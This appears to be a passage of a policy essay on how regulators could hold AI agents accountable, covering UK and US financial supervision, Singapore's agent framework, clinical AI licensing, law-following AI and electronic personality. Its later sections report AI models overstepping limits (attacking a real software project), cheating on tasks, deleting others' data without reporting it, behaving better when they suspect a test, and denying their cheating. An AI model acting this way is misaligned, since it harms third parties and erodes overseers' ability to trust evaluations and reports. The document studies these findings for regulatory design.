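A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. The regulator considers the candidate's honesty, finances, and "competence and capability". A written statement sets out what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

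The firm itself must certify, at least once a year, that less senior employees who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules require nearly all staff to act with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also delegate only to an appropriate person and oversee the delegated work effectively.

The rule on delegation assumes that a manager delegates to a person, whom the manager can interview and whose references the firm can check. If a manager lets an agent pay bills, the closest equivalent is to delegate the agent's configuration to a competent employee and check that employee's work. In a large bank, responsibility could easily be split. The technology executive might run the agent while the head of payments decides what it may do, and each might assume the other had tested those limits.

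Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager who relied too heavily on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier adequately. A manager whose bank builds an agent on another company's model could face a similar case if nobody asked how the supplier tests its updates. But regulators have rarely penalised senior managers, and this fine came five years after the disruption.

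One category of certified employee comes close to a licence for configuring automated systems. It covers people who approve the release of a trading algorithm or changes to it, or who judge whether it still complies with the firm's obligations. There appears to be no equivalent for agents that do other work. Someone who sets a payment agent's limits would need certification only if their job fell into another category, such as managing a significant business unit.

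The regime also leaves out many payment companies. It generally applies to firms authorised under the main financial services statute, and payment and e-money institutions usually hold a different kind of authorisation. If a bank and a payment app offered almost identical payment agents, only the bank would have a senior manager who was personally accountable in this way.

### What UK regulators have told deployers

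On 30 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued a joint statement on agentic AI that includes questions for deployers. The statement cannot create legal duties, but each regulator enforces laws that an agent's actions can breach, so a deployer that cannot answer the questions may already have a legal problem. For example, the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law, whether a salesperson or a chatbot misled the customer.

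Deployers have to reconcile duties that different regulators enforce. Detailed logs help a bank work out why an agent made a payment, as the FSB recommends, but data protection law prohibits keeping more personal data than necessary. The agent's log might contain every invoice it read, including one from a private clinic. Whoever decides which parts to keep, and for how long, needs to understand both payments and privacy.

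The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. The FCA does not authorise all of these companies. A company that only supplies software to a bank usually needs no authorisation, so the bank may have to write those expectations into its contract with the supplier. But a platform whose own agent arranges investments for users may be carrying on a regulated activity and need authorisation itself.

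### FINRA and the qualified supervisor

American brokers already have a binding duty that suits AI agents fairly well. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its business through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The firm must assign a registered principal, who has normally passed an exam for supervisors, to each type of business that requires registration. It must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that its supervisors are qualified by experience or training. The rule applies whatever technology the firm uses.

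In its annual oversight report in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority that a user meant to give them, and take several steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, similarly advises brokers to consider stronger testing and monitoring of agents and more training for staff.

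The report creates no new obligations, but if an agent sent customers misleading messages for a month, FINRA could charge the firm under Rule 3110 and point out that the report had described the risk beforehand. The supervisor's qualification is the weak point, because a principal can pass the exam by knowing securities rules well without knowing how an agent fails. The exam for people who design trading algorithms has the same problem.

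### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, applies to every industry, and covers agents from design to use. The authority intends to update it as practice develops.

Deployers first decide whether a task suits an agent. They consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, what data the agent would see, and whether the agent would only read from other systems or also change them. They then limit the agent's tools and permissions to the minimum. An agent acting for an employee should not have more access than the employee has, so nobody can use it to open files they could not open themselves.

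People then approve actions at set checkpoints. Suitable checkpoints include when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, and when an action would exceed a limit the user has set, such as a maximum purchase. The framework is more specific than most about the people who give approval. Deployers should train them to recognise common ways in which agents fail, such as relying on an outdated policy, and should audit whether their oversight works. Approval requests should be short and include the context needed to judge them.

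The framework also divides responsibility more explicitly than the FSB does. In the deploying firm, senior decision-makers set the goals and permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the rules for its use. The deployer should settle by contract the responsibilities of the model's developer and of the companies that supply the agent or its tools. Users need to know what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong.

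This division could leave too much to users. A small business owner who switches on a payment agent and chooses its spending limit both uses and configures it, but the company that designed the settings screen is much better placed to know which limits are dangerous.

The framework has no penalties of its own. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on how financial firms should manage AI risk, including risk from agents. Such guidelines are not law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how well the firm manages risk.

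### A payment agent, control by control

Suppose a UK bank offers small businesses an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. A café owner lets it pay 14 regular suppliers. The table shows the controls, the advice behind them, and the nearest binding rule for the bank.

| Control | Setting for the café | Where the advice comes from | Nearest binding UK rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | £600 a payment and £1,500 a day | FSB and Singapore | Payment law lets the bank and customer agree a limit but does not require one |
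| Approved payees | 14 suppliers, each with an account number | Singapore's limits on what an agent can reach | Most banks must check whether a new payee's name matches the account, but need not keep a list |
| Approval trigger | Any new payee, changed account or unusually large bill | The FSB's final text and Singapore | The customer must consent to a payment or series of payments |
| Log | The invoice, the agent's steps and any approval | FSB and Singapore | If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded it properly |
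| Alert | A message to the owner and the bank's fraud team | FSB and Singapore | The bank must have effective risk controls, but no general rule sets who must see an alert or how quickly |
| Stop | The owner or the bank can halt all payments | FSB and Singapore | The bank must block further use after a customer reports that someone has misused their means of payment |

On Monday the dairy sends its usual bill for £380, and the agent pays it. On Tuesday a criminal sends a convincing invoice for £540 in the coffee supplier's name, with a new account number. The amount is within the limit and the supplier is on the bank's list, but the list also contains account numbers, so the agent has to ask the owner first. If somebody had chosen months earlier to list only names, the agent might have paid without anyone looking at the payment.

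The request could still fail if it shows only "Coffee supplier, £540", because the owner will probably approve it between two customers. If it also shows that the supplier's account number has changed since last month, and suggests phoning the supplier on its old phone number, the owner has a reason to stop. The bank's staff know about invoice fraud, which the owner may know little about, but only the owner has dealt with the supplier.

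The bank also has to choose how often to ask owners for approval. Suppose 20,000 businesses use the agent and each has three invoices a day, or 60,000 in all. If the triggers flag 2% of them, each owner gets a request about every 17 days. If they flag 30%, each owner gets almost one a day and may soon approve them by habit, as the users of Claude Code did. If bank staff also checked the 2%, they would have to review 1,200 payments a day. At five minutes each, that would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 people.

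Monitoring can reveal patterns that a single owner cannot see. If 60 cafés receive invoices with the same new account number in one morning, the fraud team can block that account for everybody. But if nobody reads the alerts until Monday, a faulty agent could spend £3,000 over the weekend by using the full daily limit on both Saturday and Sunday. Stopping the agent protects the owner's money only if somebody can still pay the staff and the rent by hand.

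If the criminal gets the money, it may be unclear who bears the loss. A UK bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse up to £85,000 to many people and very small businesses that a criminal deceives into sending a payment. If the owner approves the false invoice, the second rule probably applies. If the agent pays it on its own, the bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by switching the agent on, and that the criminal deceived only the software. That argument might not succeed, but lawmakers did not write either rule with it in mind.

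### Many agents at once

Each of these controls covers one agent or one firm. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that such practices are necessary but cannot catch a risk that arises only from the combined behaviour of many agents or firms. It cited a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025, when simultaneous automated selling led to about $19.3 billion in forced liquidations within an hour, with no single entity accountable. It also cited simulations by Oxford researchers in which agents colluded on prices without being programmed to.

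The crash involved trading algorithms rather than AI agents, but something similar could happen with payments. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank let agents move their savings to whichever bank seems best, up to £10,000 a day each. If a false rumour about their bank reached all the agents at once, they could withdraw £2 billion that day without any agent exceeding its limit. Every deployer might have configured its agents competently. Only a supervisor or the bank losing the deposits would see the whole pattern, and neither could switch off other firms' agents.

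### What a competent configurer would need to know

None of these texts defines competence in configuring an agent. The FSB expects overseers to have ability and training, and Singapore describes some of what approvers should learn. The Senior Managers regime and Rule 3110 make competence a legal requirement, but regulators and firms judge it for the whole job. The EU's RTS 6 and FINRA's registration of developers come closer to defining it, but only for trading.

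Whoever chooses the settings for the café's agent would need to know how invoice fraud works, how the payment system identifies an account, and how agents get around limits, for instance by splitting a bill. Few people know all three, so the job may need a small team.

A bank could test the team's work directly by running the proposed settings on a month of old payments, with 50 false invoices hidden among 10,000 genuine ones. One set of limits might catch 45 of the false invoices but interrupt 900 genuine payments, while another might catch 40 and interrupt 100. Customers would receive about seven times as many requests under the first set, so whether it would protect them better depends on how carefully they would read each one.

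## Proposals to license the agent or bind it to the law

The rules for payment agents leave competence to people, because somebody has to know enough to set good limits. Some scholars and legislators would place duties on the agent itself. Commentators often run their proposals together, but the proposals would do different things for a patient whose blood pressure tablets an agent renews:

- Under a licence, the agent could renew prescriptions only after passing an examination and a period of supervised work.
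- Under legal duties of its own, the agent would have to refuse an illegal renewal even if the clinic ordered it.
- With legal personality, the agent could own money, and an injured patient could sue it.

Some existing law already resembles these proposals. Utah requires Doctronic's AI itself to meet most telehealth duties, and the UK plans to hold driverless vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver. In both cases, though, a company bears the consequences if the machine falls short.

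### Licensing AI as a medical practitioner

Most AI tools that the FDA has cleared as medical devices do narrow tasks, but a language model can attempt almost any task a doctor gives it. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, therefore ask whether regulators should license clinical AI as they license clinicians. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* explains that the developer would get a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would decide which tasks the model may do.

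A second proposal, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2026, concerns agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Its starting point, quoted in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), is that the supply of doctors is tightening while demand for care grows.

The table's discipline row comes from Bressman and colleagues' proposal, as described in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The other rows follow the JAMA proposal, which a researcher named Bergman explained to Penn LDI. The right-hand column is an inference from how software works.

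| Stage | What the AI would have to do | What changes because software is copied and updated |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exams | One result covers every identical copy. A new version has not passed, but could sit the exam within hours |
| Supervised practice | Perform adequately on a set number of patients while clinicians review the cases | Copies in other clinics meet different patients and use different records. An update may make the reviewed cases out of date |
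| Scope | Keep to defined tasks, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing without a clinician | The clinic can enforce the limit by withholding the tool that sends prescriptions |
| Renewal | Renew the licence every one or two years, with monitoring in between | The developer may have replaced the licensed version several times by then |
| Discipline | Answer to a "digital board" that hears complaints and can order corrections, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence | A correction can reach every copy at once, and so does a suspension |

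The examination would exclude few models, since language models were already passing practice versions in 2023. A pass is also weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. Examiners can assume that someone who answers hard questions about kidney disease can also read a label and notice that two patients have the same surname. A model may answer the hard questions and still fail at these simpler tasks. An agent also has to fetch the right record and stop when a tool fails, which a written exam doesn't test.

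Supervised practice would test those things, but only for the system that the clinicians watched. A clinic builds its renewal agent from a base model plus instructions, tools, limits and a connection to its records, so one clinic could build a safe agent and another a dangerous one from the same licensed model. The JAMA proposal handles this better because it ties the licence to a setting. An agent's performance can depend on its setting, as it did for the agent that ran a shop well in Anthropic's offices but badly at a newspaper's headquarters.

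But licensing each setting would take a lot of doctors' time. Suppose 1,000 clinics adopt the agent and each has to review 300 cases at ten minutes a case. That is 50 hours per clinic, or 50,000 hours in all. If the developer replaces the model four times a year and every clinic repeats the review each time, the total is 200,000 hours, or the working year of more than 100 doctors. Even if a clinic found no serious errors in its 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be 1%. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The clinic that needs the agent most would therefore have nobody to supervise it, and doctors elsewhere would have to review its cases remotely.

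Suspending a widely used agent would disrupt care for many more patients than suspending one doctor. If 3,000 clinics each used the same agent for 40 prescription renewals a day, a suspension would send 120,000 requests a day back to doctors, who would need 2,000 hours to check them at a minute each. A board might therefore hesitate to act even on good evidence. It would need milder measures, such as removing one group of drugs from the agent's scope or ordering a return to the previous version. Bressman and colleagues would also have boards keep a public database of disciplined models to warn other clinics that use them.

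Their proposal divides liability according to the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the AI holds a restricted licence or does high-risk work. The developer would be liable once the AI works more independently on lower-risk tasks. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* adds that a clear division would help insurers to offer cover for AI. But harm may have several causes, and if the developer updated the model in the same week that the clinic raised a dose limit, each could blame the other. An editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and identifies two obstacles: defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

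### The Healthy Technology Act

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without creating any of these stages. It would add one paragraph to federal drug law, counting AI as a "practitioner" who may prescribe if a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI.

The bill includes no examination, supervised period, renewal or liability provisions, so a state would have to decide whether to add them. The FDA condition might not require much either. The routes it accepts include the one UpDoc used, which required no clinical trial, and emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The bill does not explicitly require the FDA to have examined the AI as a prescriber, although a company that sold cleared software for a new purpose would normally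 need new clearance.

*This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (Stewart, 2025) reports that physicians who study AI are optimistic about the technology but want more research before it writes prescriptions, if it ever does. Bressman and colleagues also think independent practice "may still be a stretch". The bill has been in the House of Representatives since January 2025, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

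### Agents that must obey the law

A licence would determine whether an agent may do a job. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses what an agent does when somebody tells it to break the law. Suppose a manager orders an agent to delete emails that a court has told the company to keep. A human assistant might refuse for fear of prosecution, but an agent built only to be loyal would delete them. The paper argues that developers should design agents that refuse, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

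In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that AI agents will follow the law before giving them power. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs other people to carry it out, and some of them will object. Agents that obey every order would remove that obstacle.

The proposal would impose legal duties on agents directly without giving them rights. An agent could break the law, but it could not own property or sue. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain, which recognises entities without legal personality. Spanish tax law, for instance, can treat the undivided estate of a dead person as a taxpayer. A direct duty would also fill a gap left by the many offences that depend on what somebody knew or intended. If an agent commits a fraud that nobody asked for, there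 may be no guilty person, but lawmakers could define the agent's act as unlawful and attach consequences to the company that deployed it.

One objection to binding agents to the law is that laws are too vague for a machine to follow. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating statutes into code, which works for a speed limit but not for "clinically appropriate". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can now read and reason about laws as written. That answers the technical point, but lawyers often disagree about what a law requires, and an agent that refused whenever it had a doubt would leave patients without tablets. A safer rule would require the agent to refuse only when an act is clearly illegal and to escalate when its legality is doubtful.

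Laws can also conflict. An American court might order a company to hand over records that European data protection law forbids it to send, and the agent holding them would break one law or the other. In the discussion of an early online essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe addressed part of this problem by limiting the proposal to a defined set of rules, since following every law "does indeed seem both hard and unnecessary". A critic replied there that an agent that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe was willing to bet that most people would still prefer to live among agents that scrupulously follow the law.

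The later article concentrates on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That avoids many conflicts but leaves out most of what competence-based duties cover. For example, a doctor who renews a prescription without noticing that the patient's kidneys are failing is usually negligent rather than criminal, so an agent could fully obey the criminal law and still prescribe badly.

The hardest objection is that an agent is difficult to sanction because it has no job or liberty to lose. The FSB's abandoned comparison with "synthetic employees" also fails in this respect. Defenders can answer that the developer has to train the agent to comply with the duty, and that a regulator can penalise the developer or keep the agent off the market if the agent does not.

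Adding the law to an agent's instructions would not be enough to ensure that it complies. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity exercises and told them, in increasingly strict terms, to solve the exercises legitimately. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Hernandez Delgado doubts that training can make lawful behaviour last. Even supporters are cautious, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes law-following agents as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

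### Electronic personality

An agent with duties but no property cannot pay anyone it harms. In a February 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The obvious model for electronic persons was the company, which has no body but can own assets and be sued.

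More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality fitted them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability.

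Suppose a company that uses AI agents to renew prescriptions gives each of its 3,000 agents legal personality and £100,000. One agent renews a blood thinner that it should have stopped, and the patient has a stroke and needs care costing £3 million. If the agent alone is liable, the company is shielded and the patient recovers about 3% of the cost. The other agents hold almost £300 million between them, but that money belongs to separate legal persons. If the agents shared one fund, the patient could recover the full cost, but the compensation would come from the fund, and giving the agents legal personality would add nothing.

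Lawmakers can require insurance without creating a new legal person, as they do for cars. The case for electronic personality is strongest when an agent keeps running after its company has dissolved, because there is nobody left to sue. A compensation fund would cover those victims too, as funds in many countries pay people injured by uninsured drivers. In October 2020 the European Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the EU has since extended manufacturers' liability to software.

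### Does an agent behave at work as it does under examination?

Licensing assumes that an agent that does well in a test will do well with patients. A regulator checking whether an agent obeys the law would also assume that test results predict behavior in practice, as would an insurer setting a premium for an electronic person. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether they do, mostly from cybersecurity.

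In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of these runs, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test.

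AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation where the model could do no harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave the model more and more information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let it carry on with the task or asked it directly about the attack. With more information, the model more often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was not allowed, but it attacked just as often when it carried on with the task. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful.

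This is a problem for any licence based on questions and answers. An agent could explain correctly why a doctor should check kidney function before renewing a drug, then renew the drug without checking, so an examiner would have to watch it do the job.

Watching an agent is still not enough if the examiner records only the result. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 would have passed a test based only on results, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might have gone further where attacking was easier. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much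 more often that they were being tested. AISI could not determine how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test.

The researchers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and they make no claim about other kinds of work. A prescribing agent has different tools and faces fewer situations that could lead to misconduct, so these attack rates do not predict how often it would harm a patient.

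The suspicion of being tested has since become common. On 2 December, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

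Considering that it might be in a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often its model recognises tests but hardly anything about how this affects its behaviour. Another LessWrong post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), measured the effect directly in one task that invites cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a behavioural test. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

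If the effect is real, it biases the examination. Suppose an agent treats a fraction q of its test cases as tests. It makes errors at rate a when it does so and at rate b otherwise. The examiner then measures

error rate in the test = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose the agent suspects a test in 96% of examination cases, makes no errors when it does, and makes errors in 1% of cases when it doesn't. The examiner would find four errors in 10,000 cases. If the agent never suspects a test at work, it would make 100 errors in 10,000 patients, 25 times as many. If it suspects a test equally often at work, the difference disappears. These error rates are invented, and an agent may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. A larger examination would measure the examination error rate more precisely but would not remove the bias.

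Tests can still distinguish between models. In December the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

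GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a licence for one model should not cover others in its family. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A licensing board could reasonably refuse to license the last two. Misconduct during an evaluation is good evidence against an agent, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take it seriously even when the model suspects a simulation. A score of 0.8% is weaker evidence in an agent's favour, because the agent might behave worse outside the evaluation.

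Other agents can also change an agent's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This influence could matter in cases like the loan refused by a chain of five agents, and a board that examined each agent separately would not see it.

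A disciplinary board also could not rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test in July cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. The board would need logs from a system the agent cannot alter.

### More tests than any doctor, but nothing to lose

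Despite these problems, a regulator can examine an agent far more thoroughly than a person. The three parts of the US medical exam contain about 1,000 questions. A regulator could test an agent on 30,000 simulated patients in a weekend, including combinations of diseases that a doctor might see once in a career. If the agent made no serious errors, and if it behaved the same way at work, the regulator could be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors was below 0.01%. The regulator could also present the same patient twice with only the sex or ethnicity changed, and repeat the whole exam after each update. Nobody can test a doctor this way, and a doctor's last full exam may have been 30 years ago.

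Testing an agent on real cases can reduce the bias that arises when it suspects a test, because real cases lack the oddities that reveal a simulation. A clinic could run the agent alongside its doctors without acting on its output, which is one of the options in the FDA's discussion paper. The patient can answer only the doctor or the agent at a time, but the results still seem a better basis for a licence than an exam score. After granting the agent more freedom, the clinic could continue these parallel runs for a random sample of requests.

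Testing cannot give the agent a reason to be careful. A doctor who fears losing a licence may check a dose again at the end of a long shift. Such fear matters less for an agent, which does not get tired, and the lawyers who filed invented citations show that it often fails to make people careful. But a company decides when to release an update, how much to spend on testing and whether to tell clinics about a fault, and the company responds to money even though its software does not. If it earns £2 for each of 120,000 renewals a day, a suspension costs it £240,000 a day, which gives it a good reason to look for faults before the board does.

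A company would therefore have to hold the agent's licence. The licence could cover one tested version and a narrow list of drugs, and lapse if the company stopped carrying enough insurance to pay for a patient's lifelong care. The agent would have to meet the standard, and if it failed, the company would lose the income and pay the patient.
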